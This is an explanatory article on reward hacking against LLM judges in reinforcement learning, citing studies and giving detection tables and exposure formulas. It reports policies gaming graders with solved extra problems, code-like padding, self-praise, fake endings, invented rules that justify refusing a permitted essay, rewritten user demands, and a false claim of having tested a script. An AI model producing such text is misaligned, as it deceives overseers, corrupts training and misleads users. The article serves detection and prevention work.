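# How trained models learn to distract the LLM judge that grades them, and how to prevent it

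## How a judge turns a response into a reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several answers to a question. A grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a sum or a computer program, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare a number with the answer key or run some tests. Essays and medical advice can't be checked this simply, so developers often use a second language model, called the *judge*, to grade them.

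Training of this kind raises the judge's score, but a higher score does not always mean better work. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without improving at the intended task. A policy can do this by adding text that raises the score but does not help answer the question, such as a second problem already solved, a block of code, a claim of success or an invented instruction. The ordinary training step is enough to produce this behaviour, even if nobody programs it and the policy has no plan to deceive anyone.

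### One training step

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small policy on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Each run had 300 steps, and at each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. A script extracted the contents of the last "box" in each answer, the mark-up in which models conventionally put a final result, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. It pasted this text into a fixed prompt for the judge, along with the correct answer and, for some judges, the question. A typical prompt asked for a 1 if the two answers were mathematically equivalent and a 0 if they were not. If the judge's output had no readable verdict, it counted as a rejection.

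The rewards then went to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result of the comparison is the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

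Suppose the judge accepts one answer out of eight. The accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.47, and each of the seven rejected answers gets −0.35. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets only +0.54 and each rejected answer gets −1.62. These figures use the sample standard deviation, as Lyu and colleagues do. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. An accepted answer therefore gets an advantage several times larger on a question the policy nearly always gets wrong than on an easy one, whether or not the answer is right.

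GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far one update can move the policy. In the basic version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned the reward. If the judge accepts a wrong solution followed by an irrelevant paragraph, GRPO reinforces the solution and the paragraph equally. But other answers in the group may contain similar wrong solutions without the paragraph, and GRPO makes those less likely. Over many groups, the increases and decreases for the wrong solutions largely cancel, leaving a net increase for the irrelevant paragraph.

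### False positives

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the objective of such training as the probability that the grader accepts a response, averaged over prompts and sampled responses. Correctness affects this objective only through the grader's decisions, so training also rewards wrong answers that the grader accepts. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) of a judge is the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct.

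A single false positive rate can mislead, because it depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. One judge in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues graded the policy's ordinary answers with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) of 0.979, but accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer on 63% of problems. Newer models vary. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year and given the same prompt, never did.

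Only some false positives are dangerous in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates random errors, which are unrelated to the response's content, from systematic errors, which occur when the response has a certain feature, such as a particular word or layout. Training can teach a policy to produce the feature that triggers a systematic error. Random errors give the policy no such feature to learn, and they mostly just slow training down. In an experiment by Lv that the survey covers, a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards, though a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. Appended text that raises the score causes a systematic error. If a policy occasionally writes such text, it will receive reward for it, and GRPO will make the text more common.

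### Kinds of judge

Some judges compare the response with a correct answer, and others have to evaluate it without one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that takes the question, a reference answer and the response, and outputs YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes judges with and without a reference among its baselines. Both kinds rate the response from 1 to 10, and the trainers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. Large developers mix methods. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, lists rule-based rewards, a language model that scores responses against a reference, and a reward model, trained on human preferences, that outputs a number without a reference.

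Giving a judge a reference answer reduces its task to a comparison but does not make it safe. The judges that accepted a lone bracket all had the reference in their prompts.

A judge can also score one response at a time or compare several. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) calls scoring one response pointwise evaluation, comparing two pairwise, and comparing more than two listwise. GRPO needs a number for each response, so comparisons have to be converted into scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared every response in a group with every other and used each response's share of wins as its reward. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge.

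For open-ended questions, the judge often grades the response against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. In a separate call for each criterion, the judge receives the question, the whole response and that criterion, and answers True or False. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Because every call includes all of the policy's text, an added paragraph can affect the verdict on every criterion.

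Zhang and colleagues also tried ratings from 0 to 10 in place of True and False. Ratings gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because they produce fewer ties, so more groups provide a training signal. But finer scores also let small differences earn large advantages, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If seven answers score 2.0 and the eighth scores 2.1, the eighth gets the same advantage of +2.47 as a lone acceptance among seven rejections (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor). So if nothing else separates the answers, a judge that slightly prefers those with an irrelevant paragraph can reward the paragraph as strongly as a judge that accepts answers with it and rejects those without it. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, leaves out the division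 and so keeps small differences small.

Judges also differ in whether they reason before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues distinguish judges that write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. In Liu and colleagues' work, the most thorough judges wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per verdict on average, and the least thorough wrote 43.

### Why the judge receives everything as one text

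A judge's prompt combines the criteria, question, reference and response into a single sequence of tokens, which is the language model's only input. Al Masoud and colleagues define the judge's score as a function of the concatenated input and context. Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking, but in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues most judges received the whole filled-in prompt as a single user message, so those tokens did not separate the grading instructions from the policy's answer.

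*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A database engine can handle commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can guarantee that data never runs as a command. But a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C gives an example close to grading, in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve it.

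Prompt writers use labels to try to show the judge where a response starts and ends. The judge prompt in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for example, puts one line of text before the assistant's answer and another after it. Such labels may help a judge, but they are ordinary text, so a policy can write text that resembles them.

Because the judge reads its input as a single sequence, added text can affect the verdict even when it contains no instructions. For example, a response might add a second problem with a correct solution. The judge computes its verdict from those tokens too, and nothing in the input format marks them as irrelevant.

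### What counts as appended text

J(q, a) is the score a judge gives to answer a on question q, averaged over repeated calls if the judge's output varies. A text s is *appended text* if it does nothing to answer q but J(q, a followed by s) is higher than J(q, a).

In an invented example, the policy must find the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, which is 72 km/h. All eight of its answers give 75 km/h, and the judge scores seven of them 2 out of 10. The eighth answer continues with a different train, which covers 150 km in 3 hours. It correctly calculates that train's speed as 50 km/h and adds that the calculation has been checked. The judge works through this second calculation, finds no mistake and scores the answer 8 out of 10. The eighth answer therefore gets an advantage of +2.47, even though it is as wrong as the others about the first train.

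The two halves of the definition need different evidence. Anyone with access to the judge can measure the rise in score by grading the answer with and without s. A person or a *reference judge* has to decide whether s helps with the question. A reference judge is a stronger or independent grader that checks the training judge and never supplies reward; Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B in this role. Text that actually checks the 75 km/h, say by multiplying it by 2.5 and comparing the result with 180, would not be appended text even if it raised the score, because it bears on the question. Padding that lifts a correct answer from 7 to 9 does fit the definition, since the answer need not be wrong.

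In real training runs, policies have appended text that distracts the judge, such as code strings in *Gaia2* (2026) and self-praise in the runs by Liu and colleagues. Three related hacks also raise a judge's score, and a trainer who confuses them with appended text may choose the wrong remedy.

The policy may submit a stock phrase instead of an answer. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed into responses such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A simple length check will often catch these responses. Most measured false-positive rates for judges concern replacements of this kind, so they do not directly measure how judges would grade a wrong answer followed by the same phrase.

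Alternatively, only the style may change. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), nearly all of the smallest Qwen policy's responses came to begin with "Unfortunately" and a set formula, and many were truthful. The policy in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) drifted towards very long, repetitive and excessively polite responses. Because style runs through the whole answer, there may be no separate passage to cut out. Style changes and appended text can overlap, since a polite closing sentence that raises the score is both.

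The policy may also write a fluent wrong solution. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may mark very long incorrect responses as correct. All of such a response is about the question, and its fault is in the reasoning. Unlike appended text, the faulty part can't be cut without removing the answer.

### Two senses of attention

The claim that appended text draws the judge's attention away from the question can mean two things. In the everyday sense, attention is what the judge's written reasoning focuses on, as when the judge in the train example spent its reasoning on the second train. When a judge writes a critique, anyone can look for this in the transcript. Liu and colleagues found judgments in which GPT-4.1 treated requirements invented by the policy as genuine requests from the user. But a judge that outputs only a verdict leaves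 no reasoning to read, and a critique written after the verdict cannot have shaped it.

In the technical sense, attention is a set of numbers inside the network. As the model processes a token, each of its many attention heads assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. A head's weights add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each position. A transcript does not contain these weights, so someone with access to the model's internals has to record them while the judge runs and choose which layers, heads and positions to examine. A judge may discuss the second train at length without any unusual pattern in the weights, or give the tokens about it heavy weight and still reject the answer.

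## Recognising appended text in a policy's outputs

The published examples of appended text come from a handful of training runs, mostly with small policies. The examples differ a lot, partly because the graders had different weaknesses. Knowing these examples helps people spot similar text sooner in a new run, though the exact text will probably vary.

### A second, solved problem

Something similar to the second train in the example above appeared in a real training run. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the correct answers. They rewarded each response according to a language model's confidence in it, because models tend to be less confident when they lack the knowledge to answer.

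At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If all the probabilities are equal, the model has no idea what comes next. *Self-certainty* measures how far the probabilities are from this state, averaged over the response:

self-certainty = −(1 / (n × V)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i, given the question and the response so far. (Each position contributes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution.)

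In an invented example with a vocabulary of four tokens, the self-certainty at a position is 0 if each token has a probability of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. If a response has 200 tokens with an average of 0.43, and the policy appends 300 tokens with an average of 2.08, the score rises from 0.43 to (200 × 0.43 + 300 × 2.08) / 500 = 1.42, although the original 200 tokens are unchanged. With 600 appended tokens, it would be 1.67. Dividing by the length of the response therefore does not protect the score against padding that is easy to predict.

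Zhao, Kang and colleagues compared a frozen copy of the starting model as grader with the policy itself, which changed with every update. Under the frozen grader, at around the 100th update, the policy began to append another, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy on validation problems collapsed. When the policy graded itself, this did not happen and training remained stable.

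A solved problem is natural padding under this reward, because a familiar problem with a routine solution is predictable. The run shows that ordinary training can lead a policy to append a second, solved problem. It did not test whether this would mislead a judge that reads the response, because the grader only computed a statistic, without reasoning about the response or giving a verdict.

It is also not obvious why updating the grader should help, since a policy that often writes solved problems will presumably become confident about them too. The updated grader did not always prevent the behaviour. When the researchers switched to a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved the given problem and went straight on to an unrelated one even before training. Training with the updated grader made this more common, and the model's behaviour collapsed early in the run. The researchers then simplified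 the system prompt, cut the learning rate and sampled 16 responses per problem instead of seven. Training then went smoothly, but because they made all three changes together, it is unclear which of them mattered.

When a transcript contains a second problem after the answer, the model may have had that habit from the start, as with the 7-billion-parameter model. Readers should therefore also look at responses from before training. If the habit was already there, they should check whether the reward is making it more common.

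### Bulk

A judge that does read the response can fail on text that hardly anyone could follow. *Gaia2* tests agents (language models that act through software tools) on a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and messaging apps. Annotators recorded the actions that solve each task, and a checking program compares the agent's actions with theirs. Some fields, such as an email's ID, must match exactly. For free text, a language model judge receives the task, the annotator's text and the agent's text, and decides whether the two texts are equivalent.

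In some tasks, the agent only has to look something up and tell the user the answer. This changes nothing on the phone, so the checker ignores the lookup steps, and the reward depends almost entirely on one comparison between two messages. When the developers used the checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code.

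In the published example, the agent had to find which contact the user had the most calendar events with. Its message began sensibly, with a sentence about counting the events and a heading for the result. It then had a long tangle of nested template commands, the kind of code that fills in the blanks on a web page, where the name should have been. The message never named anyone, but the judge accepted it.

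The developers say the code overwhelmed the judge. The judge may instead have mistaken commands for finding the answer for the answer itself, and the example includes no reasoning from the judge that would show which explanation is right. The developers added a check on the style of the message, the same for every task, and report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking. They give no rates for before and after. A style check may be harder to fool in this way because it does not involve the correct answer, and a message full of template commands is a bad message to a phone user whatever the question was.

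The finished checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. But these runs came from agents built on a variety of models, not from a policy that had been trained against the checker for hundreds of steps and could have learned to exploit its mistakes. A high score on this test therefore doesn't rule out the kind of failure the developers had seen in training.

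Added text can also be readable. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the policy had to predict the next line of a conversation. A Qwen2.5-3B judge scored how close the prediction was in meaning to what the person had said, and how much of the same information it contained. The policy wrote at great length, put several alternative lines in parentheses, repeated recent turns word for word and asked needless questions. Offering several guesses makes it more likely that one contains what the judge rewards, and neither criterion penalised the wrong ones.

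The judge's scores rose throughout training, but in blind comparisons, human raters never preferred the trained policies' lines to the real ones. Better filters stopped some of the simpler tricks. The researchers also added a reward based on length, which led to other hacks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but using it as the training judge would have cost too much.

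### Claims of success

A response can also include a statement that it is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge, Qwen3-32B, received the response with all the criteria and returned true or false for each, without explanation. Before reinforcement learning, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the policy to imitate sample answers. A larger model had written these answers with access to the rubric and instructions to get the highest possible score.

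After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, many of the policy's responses described an answer without giving one. For a question that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy wrote that its response presented each step, labelled every section clearly and met the rubric criteria. It also wrote that the response was at least 7,000 words long, which would have exceeded the judge's limit of 8,192 tokens. The judge gave the response full marks. A differently prepared policy wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

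To find out how much such claims raised scores, Wang and colleagues searched 4,096 responses for keywords and phrases that claimed correctness or mentioned the rubric. The search flagged 3,082 (75%). They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The mean score of all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A program then removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer, which lowered the mean to 0.40.

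The other 1,014 responses kept their original scores, so the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 points on average. The final figure of 0.40 is still an estimate, because some responses without the keywords may have had the same fault, and the stricter instructions may have denied some honest responses credit they deserved. But Qwen3-32B did both gradings, so it was evidently able to detect the missing content, even though it failed to do so when it only had to return a list of true and false.

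The policy with the different preparation had also learned from the larger model, but it wrote its own answers while the larger model supplied next-token probabilities at each point. The search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's responses, and regrading those lowered its mean score from 0.894 to 0.889. The claims were therefore rare, but this result doesn't show that the new instructions are fair to honest answers, because nearly all of the policy's responses kept their old scores.

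The two kinds of preparation led to much closer scores in a separate test on held-out questions, where GPT-4o-mini graded every response under similar instructions. The scores were 0.682 and 0.735 for 3-billion-parameter policies, and 0.815 and 0.829 for 7-billion-parameter ones. So the size of the problem may vary with the run, the stage of training or the grader.

The claims also damaged the training signal. In 41% of the groups at step 600, all eight responses to a question received full marks, so only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could distinguish them.

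Wang and colleagues suspect that the habit came from the sample answers. The larger model that wrote them was told to maximise its score and not to mention the rubric, but it may still have mixed claims of compliance into otherwise solid answers. The policy would have copied both, and reinforcement learning would then have favoured the claims, which were easier to produce. In another run, they asked the larger model simply to write a complete answer, and the policy learned to write outlines instead. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it produced a list of instructions to provide an example, discuss performance and give a final answer, and the judge awarded it 30 points out of 30. A rule that looked for at least five bullet points of this kind flagged 43% of responses late in the run, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.68 to 0.36.

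An outline of this kind replaces the answer, so it is a borderline case of appended text. It appears in the same transcripts, though, and exploits a similar weakness in the judge, which gives a response credit for mentioning content. Reward hacking is also a concern in other work that trains with rubrics. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which used a fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick model as the rubric judge, tested whether reward shaping (adjusting the reward formula) reduces it.

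### False endings and invented requirements

Liu and colleagues' experiments produced the most elaborate appended text on record. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 sample responses from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some learned to output only a score, while others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before giving a score. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

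Reward hacking was easy to see with the score-only judges. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall, and giving the largest score-only judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt did not help.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and then sharply from somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000. Anyone who followed only the two score curves would have concluded that the policies had become very good. The researchers found out what had happened by reading the responses.

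#### What the policy wrote

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy, after 1,100 training steps with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write essays, and offered other help. It then wrote a line announcing the end of the response, but continued with a remark that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Next it listed the supposed rules, which forbade essays, texts with a word count and advice on habits, and repeated many times that the request broke the rules and that the refusal was right. The researchers checked 100 responses by hand and found the same strategy in all of them.

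The refusal needs no knowledge of the subject and leaves little room for factual mistakes. The false ending makes the text after it seem to come from someone other than the policy, so the praise reads like another grader's opinion. The invented rules supply the one fact that would make a refusal correct.

The written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b shows that the invented rules worked. The model identified what the user wanted, but then accepted that the rules prohibited a 350-word essay. It concluded that a polite refusal with a reason and alternatives was the right response, which would have been correct if the essay were forbidden. It also checked the response for manipulation, concluded "There's no adversarial content" and gave a 9.

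The judge considered this because Liu and colleagues had instructed it to in the prompt. They had seen policies write such text in early trials, so they put markers around the response and instructed the judge to treat everything between them as the response and to give a very poor score to anything written to manipulate the grade. After the policy got past these precautions, they changed the format, content and structure of the prompt, described the specific pattern in it, and added rules to the system message, which the model is supposed to obey above all other text. The judge still did not detect the pattern, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist prompt injection and to give the system message priority.

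The researchers also tested a KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalises the policy for moving its token probabilities away from those of the starting model. The policy hacked the judge at all four penalty weights they tried, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. But they ran this test only with the Llama policy and the largest score-only judge. The runs with reasoning judges had no KL penalty by default, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the false endings.

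#### Why the reference judge fell for it too

The reference judge was wrong in the same way as the training judges, probably because of how the small judges learned to reason. Liu and colleagues trained a second set of reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores without its written reasoning. Policies trained against these judges learned to fool them, but did not get high scores from gpt-oss-120b. A small judge that copies the large one's reasoning seems to copy some of its errors too, and a policy can then find those errors without being trained against the large judge.

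The judges' accuracy on ordinary responses did not reveal this. The researchers measured how far each small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9 when trained on the written reasoning and 85.1 when trained without it. The largest score-only judge scored 87.8.

Shared training can't be the whole explanation, however, because the text also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 was the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, the latter mostly on software and mathematics. The scores below are roughly the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for style.

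| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The pointwise row shows the results for the policy with the false refusals. In creative writing, this small model ranked above Gemini 2.5 and far above a Llama model almost nine times its size. It did less well on the hard prompts, possibly because the benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer to those prompts before reading the others, which may make it less likely to accept that the question was forbidden. The hard prompts also cover different subject matter, so this is only a guess.

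Among the policies trained with pointwise judges, only Llama reached this level. The two Qwen policies fell short, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. The result therefore shows that a policy can reach this level, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

#### The version that rewrites the request

In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge compared responses in pairs, and the Llama policy learned a different trick, which also worked on the hard prompts. In the published example, the user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a short script, then restated the user's request with extra demands: two headings with exact wording, one particular script, and a specific last word. It then added a second copy of the script that met every demand, followed by statements that the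 output was correct and complete. The rest was mostly a long series of announcements that the text, the file or the conversation was over, interrupted by more copies of the altered request.

GPT-4.1 first wrote its own answer, as the benchmark requires. That answer had the two headings and the specific last word, so GPT-4.1 was already following the altered request before it compared the responses. It then faulted the other response, a detailed script from OpenAI's o3-mini, for using the wrong headings, library and ending, though the user had specified none of these, and declared the policy's response significantly better.

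In pointwise grading, an invented demand can only make the policy's own response look better. In a pairwise comparison, it also makes the rival response look worse, because that response was written without the demand and will almost certainly fail to meet it. Without the correction for style, the policy won 99.2% of the creative writing comparisons and 97.2% of the comparisons on hard prompts.

The response also contained claims that a careful reader could have refuted without running any code. The policy wrote that the script needed only Python's standard library, right after listing two other packages it needed. It also reported a successful test on a Mac, although it only wrote text and had no computer to test the script on.

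### What to look for in a transcript

It helps to start with the user's question and look for the answer before reading the rest of the response. In many of the cases above, the answer was missing, and the text that raised the score surrounded the place where it should have been. Most of these responses are long and look busy, unlike the bare stock phrases described earlier. The table lists suspicious signs and possible harmless explanations for them.

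| Sign | Where to look | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A second problem, usually with its solution | After the final answer, especially if responses have suddenly become longer | The model did this before training |
| Code or template commands in place of words | Where a name, number or sentence should be | The user asked for code |
| Several alternative answers | In parentheses or after the first answer | The question invites options |
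| Statements that the response is correct, complete or long enough | In the closing lines, or near words such as "rubric" and "criteria" | A real check, with its working shown |
| Instructions to explain or provide something | In bullet points that begin with a command | The user wanted advice or a plan |
| An announcement that the response has ended | Anywhere with more text after it | A document that needs a closing line |
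| A rule or demand that the prompt does not contain | In any passage that restates the request | The rule is in a system message that the reader hasn't seen |

The last sign is the hardest to see in the response alone, because an invented demand can look reasonable. The reader has to compare it with the original prompt. If the judge writes out its reasoning, the reader can check that against the prompt too. A judge that cites a rule or requirement missing from the prompt has taken it from the response.

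A keyword search can cover far more responses than a person can read, but it finds only wording that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues needed separate rules for claims of success and for outlines, and they note that the outline rule also catches good advice. It therefore makes sense to read some high-scoring responses that no rule has flagged. The late jump in Liu and colleagues' runs is a reason to keep reading well past the first few hundred steps, and to read most closely after a sudden rise in the reward.

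A policy may still be exploiting its judge even if its outputs show none of these signs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini graded medical and scientific answers during training, and three stronger models checked its decisions. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged to be newly satisfied, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the shares stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

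Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 describe what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 such decisions. In 36% of them, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted a response that met only some. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. These categories describe the judge's mistakes and not the policy's text, so some of the responses could still contain claims of success. But a judge can make any of these mistakes about an answer that sticks to the question throughout and so has no extra passage to find.

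## Predicting which text a policy will find

A judge may wrongly accept many kinds of text, but in Lyu and colleagues' experiments no policy exploited more than two of them in one run. Training can only reward text that the policy writes, so the kinds it exploits depend on the policy as well as the judge.

### How text spreads without a plan

A passage that a policy writes by chance becomes more common if the judge rewards it, even if the policy has no information that a judge exists.

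Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that this process follows the *Price equation*, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a feature that a reader can recognise from the text alone, the equation is:

change in the feature's share of responses = Cov(w, s)

Here s is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise, and w is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 4% of responses contain a second solved problem, and the update makes those responses 10% more likely on average. Their share then grows by 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, from 4% to 4.4%. If no response has the feature, the covariance is zero and the share cannot change. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so real shares are rarely exactly zero. But text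 that the policy never samples earns no reward, so it can become more common only as a side effect of updates to other text.

A feature can become more common during training without causing the reward. Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy with 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts, attached a label to some answers, and gave no reward for the label. It still became more common if good answers carried it more often than bad ones. A passage that spreads during training may therefore be harmless text that appears more often in good answers.

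Growth in the share of accepted responses that are wrong can also speed itself up. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* finds two influences on this share. One always increases it, and gets stronger as the share rises. The other depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. It adds to the growth if they do, and can reverse it if they favour correct answers over accepted errors.

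### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues proposed a simple way to predict which text will spread first. They multiply the judge's false-positive rate for a kind of text by the policy's *propensity*, which is how often the policy produces that kind of text before training starts:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Exposure is the expected share of all responses that earn a reward through this kind of text at the start of training. Multiplying it by the number of responses per step gives the expected number of such rewards per step. The table shows an invented example with 256 responses per step.

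| Kind of text | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of success | 1.2% | 90% | 1.08% | 2.8 |
| Second solved problem | 4% | 50% | 2.00% | 5.1 |
| Invented instruction | 0.3% | 100% | 0.30% | 0.8 |
| Polite closing line | 6% | 5% | 0.30% | 0.8 |

The second solved problem should spread first, although the invented instruction has the highest false-positive rate and the polite closing line has the highest propensity. Someone who only tested the judge or only read the policy's outputs would therefore focus on the wrong text.

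If a text needs about 400 rewarded responses to take hold, the second solved problem should do so after 400 / 5.12 ≈ 78 steps. The claim of success would need about 145 steps, and the other two about 520. These estimates are probably too late, because a text becomes more common while it is collecting rewards. In the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the patterns that spread first had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then, at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate that their starting exposure implied. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs:

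ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(expected rewarded responses per step)

For the second solved problem, this gives step 52, with a 90% range from about step 28 to step 98.

### Why hard questions invite exploitation

Exposure counts rewards, but some rewards move the policy more than others. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, GRPO gives each accepted answer this advantage:

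advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts 20% of answers, as it might on hard questions, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1.87. If it accepts 64%, which is more typical of easy questions, the advantage is 0.70. A wrong answer that gets past the judge therefore has about 2.7 times as much influence when the question is hard.

A text also loses ground each time the judge rejects an answer that contains it. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the advantage of an answer with a given kind of text is about:

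√(7/8) × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This is positive only if the judge accepts the text more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. The second solved problem has an average advantage of +0.70 on the hard questions, but −0.27 on the easy ones, because its 50% chance of acceptance is lower than the usual 64%. So it should spread first on hard questions but would become rarer on easy ones. The claim of success would still become more common on easy questions, but its average advantage would be 0.51 instead of 1.64.

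Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would narrow this difference but not remove it. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted answer would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on their hard questions and 0.33 to 0.39 on their easy ones.

### Testing the prediction

To test their formula, Lyu and colleagues chose 14 kinds of text that other researchers had already used to fool judges, such as lone symbols, planted verdicts and bare claims of correctness. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step.

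The researchers therefore raised the propensities deliberately. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that the same pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This separated propensity from the judge's weaknesses. Before each run, they estimated the propensities from 4,000 sampled responses, measured how often the judge accepted each pattern as a complete answer, and recorded the resulting exposures.

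The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four graded runs on both hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The other three graded runs on hard questions only, to check whether the results carried over. Three control runs used a policy without seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

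Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate spread first in only six runs, and the most common pattern in only two. In five runs, the first pattern to spread was neither of these, like the second solved problem in the example. But the 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests.

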